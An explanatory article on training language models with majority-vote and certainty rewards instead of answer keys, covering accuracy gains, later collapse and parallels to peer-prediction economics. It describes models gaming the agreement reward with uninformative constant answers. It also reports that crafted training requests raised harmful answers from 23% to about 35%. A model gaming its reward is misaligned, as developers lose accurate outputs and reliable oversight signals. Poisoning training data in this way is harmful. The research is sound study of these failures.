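# Collapse toward uninformative agreement when models are rewarded for self-consistency

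## How a language model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

A large language model writes text one word piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one, so it can give different answers to the same question. Developers often improve a model's reasoning by rewarding answers that match an answer key. Since 2025, several research groups have done this kind of training without a key. They draw multiple answers to each question, find the most common one, and reward every answer that matches it.

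Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself often raises its accuracy at first. But the reward depends only on whether answers match, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked a question gets as much reward as one that is always right. So does a model that gives the same answer to every question. Economists faced the same problem in peer prediction, where people report things nobody can check and are paid according to how their reports compare with other people's.

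### Choosing an answer by vote

Before the vote was used in training, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to choose a model's answer without changing its parameters. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning before answering, randomly sampled 40 responses to each question, and chose the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM-540B got 74.4% correct with this method, up from 56.5% with the usual practice of generating a single response by taking the most probable token at every step.

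They hypothesized that majority voting works because different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. If a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, however, the vote returns that mistake. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, still count the majority answer among the most reliable ways to raise accuracy without labels, and they describe a growing number of methods that use the vote as a training signal.

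### Reinforcement learning, and why labels run out

Reinforcement learning treats the model as a policy, written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a question $x$, with $\theta$ standing for the model's parameters. In the standard setting a program compares the final answer with a known correct one and pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is the gold reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

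$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

by moving the parameters along its gradient, the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. The advantage $A$ sets the size of the step and whether it follows that direction or its opposite. In its simplest form, $A$ is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward on that question.

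Nobody knows that average exactly, so trainers estimate it. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws a group of $G$ responses to the same question and scores each one against the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \mu=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j-\mu)^2}.$$

*Klear-Reasoner* (2025), a paper on training a reasoning model, uses this version and divides by the full group size when computing the standard deviation. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Practical versions also limit how far one update can move the policy, and many penalize drift from the starting model.

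The optimiser works the same way whatever the source of the reward $r$. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the reward source, which defines what counts as good, from the optimiser, which turns the reward into a change of parameters. A developer who lacks an answer key can therefore compute $r$ another way and leave the rest of the training setup unchanged.

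Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself removes the need for an answer key, which can be hard to produce. Someone has to write the answers to mathematics problems and the tests for programs. Creative writing and long tasks in which a model uses tools have no fixed key, since several outcomes may be acceptable. Yang and colleagues add that people cannot keep up with reading model output as the reasoning grows longer. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that once models reach or pass expert level in a field, reliable labels become hard to get no matter how much is spent.

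### The majority-vote algorithm

Two groups put the vote in the place of the key in the spring of 2025. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, called their version test-time reinforcement learning. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, called theirs self-rewarded training, or SRT. Both reported early gains close to those of gold-reward training, and both ran essentially the same loop:

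1. Draw $N$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to a question from the current model.
2. Extract the final answer from each response, ignoring the reasoning.
3. Take the most frequent answer. It serves as the pseudo-label, a stand-in for the correct answer.
4. Give reward 1 to each response whose answer equals the pseudo-label and 0 to the others.
5. Update the parameters with these rewards, then go on to new questions and new votes.

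In symbols, with $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ for the final answer in $y$ and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, the majority-vote reward is

$$\hat a(x)=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=a],\qquad r_i=\mathbf 1[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=\hat a(x)].$$

The differences lie in the set-up. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 responses for the vote and used 32 of them for the GRPO update. They trained on the test questions themselves, with the answers withheld. Shafayat and colleagues took 16 questions at a time, drew 32 responses to each, and used all 32 both to vote and to train. Their optimiser compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses and does not divide by the standard deviation. They trained mostly on large sets of competition problems and tested on other sets. In SRT, responses without a readable answer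 had no vote, and a question dropped out of the update when none of its responses had a readable answer.

The pseudo-label changes during training. Each round of voting uses the current model, so the update in one round changes the votes in the next. Within a single update, though, the label is a constant in the gradient calculation, just as a label from an answer key would be.

### One group of eight answers

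Suppose the model answers a question eight times, the default group size in the experiments of He and colleagues. Five responses give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The pseudo-label is 12, so the five responses with that answer get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is $5/8=0.625$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625\times0.375}\approx0.484$. Each response that answers 12 gets an advantage of $0.375/0.484\approx+0.77$, and each of the other three gets $-0.625/0.484\approx-1.29$.

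This calculation did not use the correct answer. The table shows these advantages next to those a gold reward would give for the same eight responses.

| Correct answer | Majority-vote advantage of 12, 15, 9 | Gold advantage of 12, 15, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.77, −1.29, −1.29 | +0.77, −1.29, −1.29 |
| 15 | +0.77, −1.29, −1.29 | −0.58, +1.73, −0.58 |
| 9 | +0.77, −1.29, −1.29 | −0.38, −0.38, +2.65 |
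| none of these | +0.77, −1.29, −1.29 | 0, 0, 0 |

If 15 is correct, the majority-vote update makes the two correct responses less likely, penalizing them as strongly as the stray 9. In the last row, all gold rewards are equal, so the question contributes nothing to gold-reward training, but majority-vote training still pushes the model toward 12.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters most when a group is nearly unanimous. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, notes that GRPO gives extra weight to questions on which rewards vary little. With seven votes for 12 and one for 15, the answer 15 gets $-0.875/0.331\approx-2.65$, about three times its value before the division. With eight votes for 12, every reward equals the mean, so the question doesn't push the model in either direction, whether 12 is right or wrong.

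### Agreement and certainty

The majority-vote reward is the commonest agreement reward, meaning a reward that depends only on how well a model's answers match other answers from the same or similar models. Softer versions exist. One of them, in a method called EMPO, pays each response the share of the group that gave an equivalent answer:

$$r_{\text{agree}}(x,y_i)=\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbf 1[\mathrm{ans}(y_j)=\mathrm{ans}(y_i)].$$

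In the group of eight, responses ending in 12 would each get a reward of $5/8$, those ending in 15 would get $2/8$, and the one ending in 9 would get $1/8$. Minority answers get some reward, but more common answers still get more.

The other family of label-free rewards pays for the model's own certainty. A typical member looks at the probability distribution over the next token at each position of a response and rewards low entropy:

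$$r_{\text{cert}}(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. The entropy $H$ is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. A certainty reward can score a single response and needs no program to extract and compare answers, so it could in principle be used on free text, where voting does not work.

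How well certainty predicts correctness depends on the model. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole response, adjusted for length. PaLM-540B then scored 74.1% on GSM8K, against 74.4% for the plain count, because it gave its right and wrong responses nearly equal probabilities. This result comes from one 2022 model, and later models may separate the two better. He and colleagues argue that agreement and certainty rewards ultimately have much the same effect, since both move probability toward answers the model already favours, which they call sharpening. Whether sharpening helps depends on whether those answers were right to begin with.

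### Measures of spread and accuracy

Two kinds of uncertainty are easy to confuse in this literature, partly because many papers report just "entropy". Answer entropy measures how spread out the final answers to one question are. If $p(a\mid x)$ is the total probability of all responses that end in answer $a$, then

$$H_{\text{ans}}(x)=-\sum_a p(a\mid x)\log_2 p(a\mid x).$$

The entropy of the answers, estimated from the group of eight, is about 1.30 bits. It would be 3 bits if all eight answers were different and zero if they were identical. Token entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token, usually averaged over the positions in a response, as in the certainty reward above.

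Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. Suppose every token in a 1,000-token response is certain except one, which is a coin toss that decides the final answer. Token entropy then averages 0.001 bits, but answer entropy is one bit. Shafayat and colleagues found the reverse in an SRT run, where the model wrote almost random tokens followed by the same boxed answer, 1, whatever the question. A monitor that tracked only token entropy would have shown rising uncertainty while the answers became identical.

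Accuracy is also measured in several ways. avg@k is the average accuracy of $k$ sampled responses, maj@k is the accuracy of their majority answer, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of them is correct. If the correct answer in the example is 15, the group scores 25% on avg@8, fails on maj@8 and succeeds on pass@8. A model can therefore gain on avg@k by giving its majority answer more often, without being able to solve anything new. Names vary between papers, and what Zuo and colleagues report as pass@1 is usually avg@16, the average over 16 responses.

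### Two ways for training to end badly

In wrong lock-in, a model puts nearly all its probability for a question on one wrong answer, though that answer can differ between questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, as it trains on problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition. The majority answer was wrong on almost every problem from the start. The share of responses giving the most common answer still rose to nearly one, and avg@32 fell to zero.

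Constant-answer collapse is the state in which the model gives the same final answer whatever the question. Distinguishing it from wrong lock-in on many questions at once requires comparing answers across questions. Agreement and accuracy alone are not enough, since answers to each question match perfectly in both cases. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this comparison for another small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, by counting how often the answer is 1. Under majority-vote training, the share of answers equal to 1 approached 100%, and the training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the proportion of questions in the data whose correct answer is 1.

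## Early gains and later collapse in training runs

The earliest majority-vote runs mostly showed gains. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students. After 80 passes over the problems, the model's average accuracy on them rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, a gain of about eight problems.

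They trained a separate copy of each model on each test set. The table gives the average accuracy of five of their models, in percent, before and after training. AMC is an easier competition, MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
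| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

On AMC, the final avg@16 of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. Training therefore did more than teach the model to give its original majority answer every time, which could not have raised its average accuracy above the initial maj@16. Its maj@16 also rose during training, so on some questions the vote must have moved from a wrong answer to the right one. On MATH-500, the accuracy curve of the 7B model stayed close to that of a model that Zuo and colleagues trained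 on the correct answers to the same questions.

They say the method might fail if the model knows too little about the task or if the training settings are poorly chosen. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45.4 points on the easiest level but only 16.8 on the hardest. In two failed runs on AIME 2024, with an unsuitable sampling temperature or batch size, entropy stayed high and the model never settled on answers.

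In the difficulty experiment, the model scored 25.9% on the easiest problems and 22.3% on the hardest before training, a strangely small difference. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, and training cut that average to 624. Some of the early failures were probably responses that hit the limit before reaching an answer, so part of the gains may have come from shorter responses.

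### A peak after a few hundred steps

Shafayat and colleagues trained the same 7B model for longer and on more data. They compared SRT with gold-reward training on three sets of problems: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from AIME competitions between 1983 and 2023, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set mostly from a competition-training website. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, which were not in the training data.

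On all three sets, SRT's peak accuracy was roughly double the model's starting accuracy. On MATH and the old AIME problems, it matched the best accuracy of the gold-reward runs. On DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as in the gold-reward run, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps at 75% of that run's final accuracy, and then fell while the gold-reward run kept improving. At 16 questions a step, the model had seen between a third and a little over half of the DAPO problems when its accuracy peaked, so repeated practice on the same questions cannot have caused the fall.

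The fall coincided with sudden rises in the majority-vote reward and in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model, which measures how much the model's token probabilities have changed. By step 1,200 the model was giving the constant answer described earlier. Its whole response to a question about perfect squares was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

MATH was safer, but accuracy collapsed there too when training went beyond two passes over the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, behaved much the same way, with stable accuracy on MATH, mixed results on the old AIME problems and a collapse on DAPO. When training used only the AIME 2024 test questions, the model settled on a consistent answer to nearly every question and accuracy held.

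### Five rewards and three kinds of decline

To test whether one bad setting could explain a collapse, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with five label-free rewards. For each reward, they varied the sampling temperature, the update batch size, the number of responses per question and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the majority-vote reward, accuracy on three competition sets at first matched or beat that of gold-reward training, then fell while the reward kept rising.

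Some settings delayed the collapse considerably, but nearly all of them still ended in it. He and colleagues then combined the most stabilizing choices in one long run, which collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the data. They conclude that the limit comes from the reward and that tuning cannot remove it. That is a reasonable conclusion from their runs on this model, but a search over four settings cannot rule out that some other design would avoid collapse.

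The five rewards failed in different ways:

| Reward | What it pays a response for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | matching the most common answer | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | next-token probabilities far from uniform, on average | slow decline |
| Probability | a high product of its token probabilities | responses shrank |
| Token-level entropy | low average uncertainty about the next token | text repeated itself |
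| Trajectory-level entropy | a high average log-probability of its tokens | text repeated itself |

The way the rewards are calculated explains the last three rows. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token. If each token has probability 0.9, ten tokens have a joint probability of about 0.35, and a hundred have about 0.00003, so a short response gets a much higher reward than a long one. Averaging removes this penalty on length but rewards repetition. Once a phrase has occurred several times, the model can predict its next repetition almost perfectly, so each repetition lowers the average uncertainty. Majority voting depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly encourage short or repetitive responses. Under majority voting or self-certainty, He and colleagues saw no full collapse within the first pass over the data.

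### What the early gains consist of

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined the early rise more closely by training Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on 7,500 MATH problems. They used self-certainty and the two entropy rewards, and left majority voting for later work. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 updates and then declined, in some runs to below its starting level. At 128 problems per update, 20 updates cover about a third of the training set.

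Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH-500 were sorted by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format. Before training, 291 responses had the right answer, 260 in the required format and 31 in the wrong one. After 20 updates, 288 were right and correctly formatted, and one was right but in the wrong format. The model's score had therefore risen by 28 problems, although it solved two fewer. After 40 updates it solved fewer still, but the paper's table is inconsistent about how many. The table's totals give 235, while its entries add up to 261.

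Formatting probably explains part of the gain in majority-vote training too, since the responses of Zuo and colleagues' models became much shorter. It is less likely to explain all of the gain, because maj@16 rose as well as avg@16. A vote over 16 attempts needs only a few finished ones, so unfinished responses should lower maj@16 much less than avg@16.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy declines because the model reconsiders its reasoning less often. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often occur where the model is uncertain how to continue, so a reward for certainty discourages both these words and the reconsideration that accompanies them. Under self-certainty training, their frequency in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. In Qwen3-4B's responses, it fell from 0.053 to 0.044 in the first 20 updates and then barely changed. The researchers did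 not test whether restoring these words would restore accuracy, so their loss could be a symptom of the decline rather than its cause.

### Training on programs

Two programs that do the same thing can look quite different, so voting on their text would be useless. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, ran every sampled program on the same test inputs and took a majority vote on the outputs.

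Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and its average accuracy rose from 30.8% to 36.9%. In a separate run, accuracy on held-out problems rose from 31.6% to about 34.5%. However, the share of problems solved by at least one of 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%, and the accuracy of the vote did not improve. The margins of error are around four points, so none of these differences is conclusive on its own. Still, the researchers trained four versions with different vote rules and group sizes, and both the share of problems solved and the accuracy of the vote fell in all four.

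In the mathematics runs, by contrast, the vote improved along with the average. Launer and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong programs that often agreed with each other and so earned the reward. They stopped each run when accuracy on a validation set levelled off, so their results don't show whether a collapse would have followed.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, did train past the peak, but with certainty rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned from a much larger model's worked solutions, on 6,753 competition programming problems. With a token-entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% that gold-reward training reached at step 100. Accuracy then levelled off or declined under all four certainty rewards, and under the self-certainty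 reward it was down to 9.3% by step 200.

Responses averaged about 7,300 tokens at step 10. By step 100 they had shrunk to between 731 and 1,049 tokens, depending on the reward, compared with about 5,300 under gold-reward training. Repetition rose more than tenfold. He and colleagues had also tested three of Jin and colleagues' four rewards, or close equivalents, and in their experiments the two entropy rewards led to padding with repeated text. All four of Jin and colleagues' rewards average over the length of the response, which He and colleagues expected to reduce the bias toward brevity, but responses still became shorter. The formula of a certainty reward is therefore a poor predictor of how a different model will fail on different data.

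Jin and colleagues also tried to build on the early gains by switching from a certainty reward to the gold reward partway through training. This did not significantly improve on using the gold reward from the beginning.

### Which models last longer

How soon a run collapses depends heavily on the model. He and colleagues compared two pairs of models under majority voting on DAPO, tracking reward accuracy, the share of responses for which the majority-vote reward equals the gold reward. Reward accuracy was close to zero by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but stayed above 0.8 for the whole run for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a version further trained on example responses improved for a while before it failed too.

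The distilled Qwen model that did not collapse is the same one that collapsed in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The reward, the subject matter and the settings all differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. Together, they mean that a model's resistance to collapse depends on how often its preferred answers are right on the task and on what exactly the reward measures, rather than being fixed.

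He and colleagues used the timing of the collapse to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary gold-reward training. Their "model collapse step" is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, meaning that almost every response now agrees with a wrong majority. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, those that collapsed later under majority voting also gained more on AIME 2024 from gold-reward training. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the gap between pass@256 and pass@1, a common estimate of how much a model could improve.

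The test also takes fairly little compute. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models failed after between 14 and 195 steps. He and colleagues estimate that this took 1.19 billion generated tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for full gold-reward training of the same models. Seven models and one small benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule, though the ranking changed little when they varied the batch size and number of responses. By their own definition, the test requires correct answers, because nobody can compute reward accuracy without the gold reward, although they describe it as needing none.

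A rival predictor is the model's initial uncertainty. Zhang et al. blended the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in varying proportions, then trained each blend with the self-certainty reward. The base model, with a token entropy of 0.812, improved clearly, while the instruction-tuned model, at 0.377, barely improved. They conclude that label-free training helps models with high initial entropy. He et al. object that their own base models had higher entropy yet collapsed sooner.

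These findings are consistent if a model can gain quickly without keeping its gains. A base model often has a lot to learn about finishing and formatting an answer, so it can improve quickly, but it may still have too little knowledge of the subject for its votes to remain reliable. The blended models differed in much more than their entropy, so that experiment can't show that entropy was the cause. Some tuned models also benefit. Zuo and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba had already trained extensively, from 72.5% to 82.5% on AIME 2024 with its long reasoning switched on.

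### When the model also writes the questions

In the experiments so far, people chose the questions. R-Zero removes that step as well. It trains two models in alternation: a challenger, which writes questions, and a solver, which answers them and learns from its own majority vote. The challenger's reward depends on how divided the solver is. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts the method to questions about images, gives the formula. With $p(a\mid x)$ for the solver's probability of answering $a$, it amounts to

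$$r_{\text{challenger}}(x)=1-2\left|\max_a p(a\mid x)-\tfrac12\right|.$$

The challenger's reward is 1 when the solver gives its most common answer exactly half the time, and 0 when it always gives the same answer. If five of eight responses give the most common answer, the reward is 0.75. This keeps the questions from becoming too easy, but it steers the challenger toward questions on which the vote is least reliable. If the solver's vote share were an accurate estimate of its chance of being right, half the pseudo-labels on questions with the maximum reward would be wrong.

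As the solver improves, the challenger has to write harder questions to keep it divided, so the labels are likely to get worse. *AERO* (2026) measured a similar decline in a related system, which trains Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions the model generates itself. The accuracy of majority-vote labels fell over five rounds to 35.06%, which means nearly two thirds of the labels were wrong by the last round. Because each round brought harder questions, this decline, unlike the collapses on DAPO, does not show that the model was getting worse at mathematics.

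### Refusals and harmful answers

The vote can reinforce any common behaviour, including how a model responds to dangerous requests. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) applied Zuo and colleagues' method to two small instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the training questions were all AMC problems, the rate of harmful answers in a separate safety test barely changed. For the Qwen model, it stayed between 21% and 25%, compared with a baseline of 22%.

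The researchers then mixed harmful requests into the training questions. Models that already refused most of these requests generally came to refuse more, while compliance stayed high or rose slightly in models that already complied with more than 80%. Requests designed to exploit the vote had a stronger effect. After training on them, the Qwen model gave harmful answers to nearly 35% of the harmful requests it had not trained on, up from 23%.

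Refusals gained more than harmful answers did. Khattar and colleagues attribute this to the program that extracts final answers, which takes the end of each response. Refusals tend to end in the same few words, so they count as agreeing, while harmful answers end in many different ways and split the vote. The apparent safety benefit may therefore depend on the extraction method, and a program that grouped answers by meaning could reverse it.

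Mathematical accuracy fell whether the model became more or less safe. The Qwen model scored 37.7% on AMC after training on mathematics alone, between 29.6% and 35.5% when the data also included ordinary harmful requests, and 19.1% when it included the specially designed ones. So someone who can add questions to the training data can damage the model's reasoning as well as its safety, without changing the reward.

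### Why entropy falls in some runs and rises in others

Token entropy fell faster under majority-vote training than under gold-reward training in experiments by He and colleagues. Jin and colleagues measured a similar quantity, the uncertainty over the tokens actually written. It fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21 under certainty rewards, but only to 0.92 under the gold reward. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, by contrast, the text became almost random.

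Training on certainty rewards is expected to lower entropy. Zhang and colleagues prove that maximizing the token-entropy reward is the same as minimizing the model's average token entropy. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it pushes answer entropy down but sets no direct target for the tokens that come before.

Those tokens can then become more uniform or more random. As long as the final answer depends on the reasoning, a model can make its answers more alike by making its reasoning more alike, and token entropy falls with answer entropy. Once the model gives the same answer whatever text comes before it, the reasoning no longer affects the reward, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model constrains it. Shafayat and colleagues set that penalty low, with a coefficient of 0.001, and the jump in KL divergence shows that it did not prevent drift.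 This account fits both sets of runs, but the experiments differed in model, optimiser and settings, and neither group varied these one at a time to find out which made the text random.

The failed runs of Zuo and colleagues also had high entropy, but because the model had not settled on any answers. High token entropy can therefore occur both before a model begins to learn and after it has collapsed. Answer entropy distinguishes the two cases, since it is high in the first and near zero in the second.

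### Signs that need no labels

Without correct answers to check against, a developer cannot compute accuracy, label accuracy or the model collapse step. They can still track reward, response length, KL divergence and entropy, but most of these also change in runs that go well.

| Sign | In a run where accuracy fell | In a run where accuracy held or rose |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | jumped toward its maximum (Shafayat and colleagues, DAPO) | also approached its maximum (Shafayat and colleagues, AIME 2024) |
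| Response length | fell from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer (Jin and colleagues) | fell from 2,339 tokens to 624 (Zuo and colleagues, easiest MATH-500 problems) |
| Token entropy | fell quickly (He and colleagues, majority vote) | fell more slowly (He and colleagues, gold reward) |

KL divergence is somewhat more informative, but it is hard to set a threshold for it. Shafayat and colleagues saw it jump sharply when accuracy began to fall, not earlier. In He and colleagues' experiments with training sets of different sizes, a run on 512 questions that collapsed had moved only about twice as far from the starting model as a run on 32 questions that did not collapse.

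Comparing answers across questions gives a clearer signal of constant-answer collapse and needs no labels, but it cannot detect wrong lock-in. Detecting that requires at least some known answers, though perhaps not many. Shafayat and colleagues located the peak of their DAPO run by holding out 1% of the problems, about 174, as a labelled check.

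## Why paying for agreement allows answers that carry no information

Long before anyone trained a language model by vote, economists and computer scientists studied how to pay people for agreeing with each other, for example about whether a restaurant is good.

In their theory, each person, or rater, observes a private signal that the others cannot see. The rater then makes a report, which may differ from the signal, and receives a payment that depends on everyone's reports. A strategy is a rule that turns signals into reports, such as "report what I saw" or "always say A". A set of strategies, one for each rater, is a Nash equilibrium if no rater can expect to earn more by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. It is a strict equilibrium if anyone who switches alone expects to earn less. Under a flat fee, for example, honesty is an equilibrium but not a strict one,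 because every report earns the same.

A game can have several equilibria, and some may give every player a higher payoff than others do. In an uninformative equilibrium, no rater's report depends on what that rater observed.

### Matching words in the ESP game

The simplest scheme is output agreement, which rewards two people when their reports match. *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) describes a popular example, the ESP game. Two strangers see the same image, type words, and score points once both have typed the same word. The rules don't ask them to describe the image, but since they cannot communicate, the easiest word to match is one for something in the picture. In four months of 2003, 13,630 players produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images.

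The designers saw that a large group of players could arrange on a website to type "a" for every image. They paired players at random and checked that partners had different internet addresses. If players suddenly began to agree faster on average, the designers could replace many partners with recordings of earlier games. They also suggested banning a pair's earlier words for the rest of its session, so that "a" would work only once. Most of these measures make it harder to coordinate on "a", but two players who both type it still score.

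Players can also give less informative labels without colluding. Someone who recognises a woodcock may type "bird" because the partner may not know the species. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic argue in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that the game encourages such obvious labels, which a statistical model of language could often predict from the labels an image already has. Von Ahn and Dabbish had tried to limit this by banning words that earlier pairs had agreed on for the same image.

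### Two raters and two kinds of picture

Suppose two raters look at the same picture, and each sees either A or B. The table gives the probability of each combination of what they see, for clear pictures and for blurred ones. In both cases, each rater sees A 70% of the time.

| First rater sees | Second rater sees | Clear pictures | Blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A | B | 0.1 | 0.2 |
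| B | A | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B | B | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each rater earns 1 if the two reports match and 0 otherwise. With clear pictures, two honest raters match with probability $0.6+0.2=0.8$, so each earns 0.8 on average. If one rater sees A, the probability that the other also saw A is $0.6/0.7\approx0.86$; for B, it is $0.2/0.3\approx0.67$. In both cases the honest report is more likely to match, so honesty is a strict equilibrium.

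If both raters always say A, however, they always match and earn 1. This is also a strict equilibrium, because a rater who switches to B while the other says A earns nothing for that picture. The raters also earn 1 if both always say B, even though B is the rarer signal. If both say B when they see A and A when they see B, they earn 0.8, the same as honest raters. Their reversed reports still carry information, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it.

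With blurred pictures, honesty is not even an equilibrium. Two honest raters each earn 0.6 on average. But when one rater sees B, the other has seen A with probability $0.2/0.3\approx0.67$, so the first does better by saying A. A rater who always says A matches an honest partner 70% of the time. The partner's best reply is to always say A too, which raises both payments to 1 and removes all information about the pictures.

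### Paying for a prediction

A rater can still learn something about the other's signal from a blurred picture. Seeing B raises the probability that the other rater saw B from 0.30 to 0.33. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the peer-prediction method, which uses such small shifts.

They begin with a case like the blurred pictures. A buyer has a bad experience with an eBay seller who has an excellent record, but still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. A reward for agreement would therefore encourage the buyer to hide the complaint. Under peer prediction, the buyer reports only their own experience. The organiser uses that report to predict another rater's, and pays the buyer according to the prediction's accuracy.

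The payment follows a strictly proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters earn the most on average by giving their true probabilities. One such rule takes the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what happened:

$$S(r_i,r_j)=\ln\Pr(\text{other rater sees }r_j\mid\text{this rater sees }r_i).$$

Here $r_i$ is the rater's own report and $r_j$ is the other rater's. For blurred pictures, a report of B becomes the prediction "A with probability 2/3, B with probability 1/3". A report of A becomes "A with probability 5/7, B with probability 2/7". If the other rater is honest, a rater who saw B expects a score of

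$$\tfrac23\ln\tfrac23+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac13\approx-0.637$$

for saying B, and

$$\tfrac23\ln\tfrac57+\tfrac13\ln\tfrac27\approx-0.642$$

for saying A. The gap is small, but it favours honesty, and the same is true for a rater who saw A. The organiser can add a constant to make every payment positive, or multiply the scores to widen the gap. Miller and colleagues use multiplication to make the effort of forming an opinion worthwhile.

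Raters don't have to do these calculations themselves, as long as they trust the organiser to do them correctly. But the organiser has to know how different raters' signals are related. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this from past ratings, and asking raters for their own beliefs when those may differ.

Honesty is a strict equilibrium under peer prediction, but raters can score higher or lower in an uninformative equilibrium. In the blurred-picture example, honest raters score about −0.61 on average. Each rater scores $\ln(5/7)\approx-0.34$ if both always say A, and $\ln(1/3)\approx-1.10$ if both always say B. In both cases, neither rater gains by changing alone.

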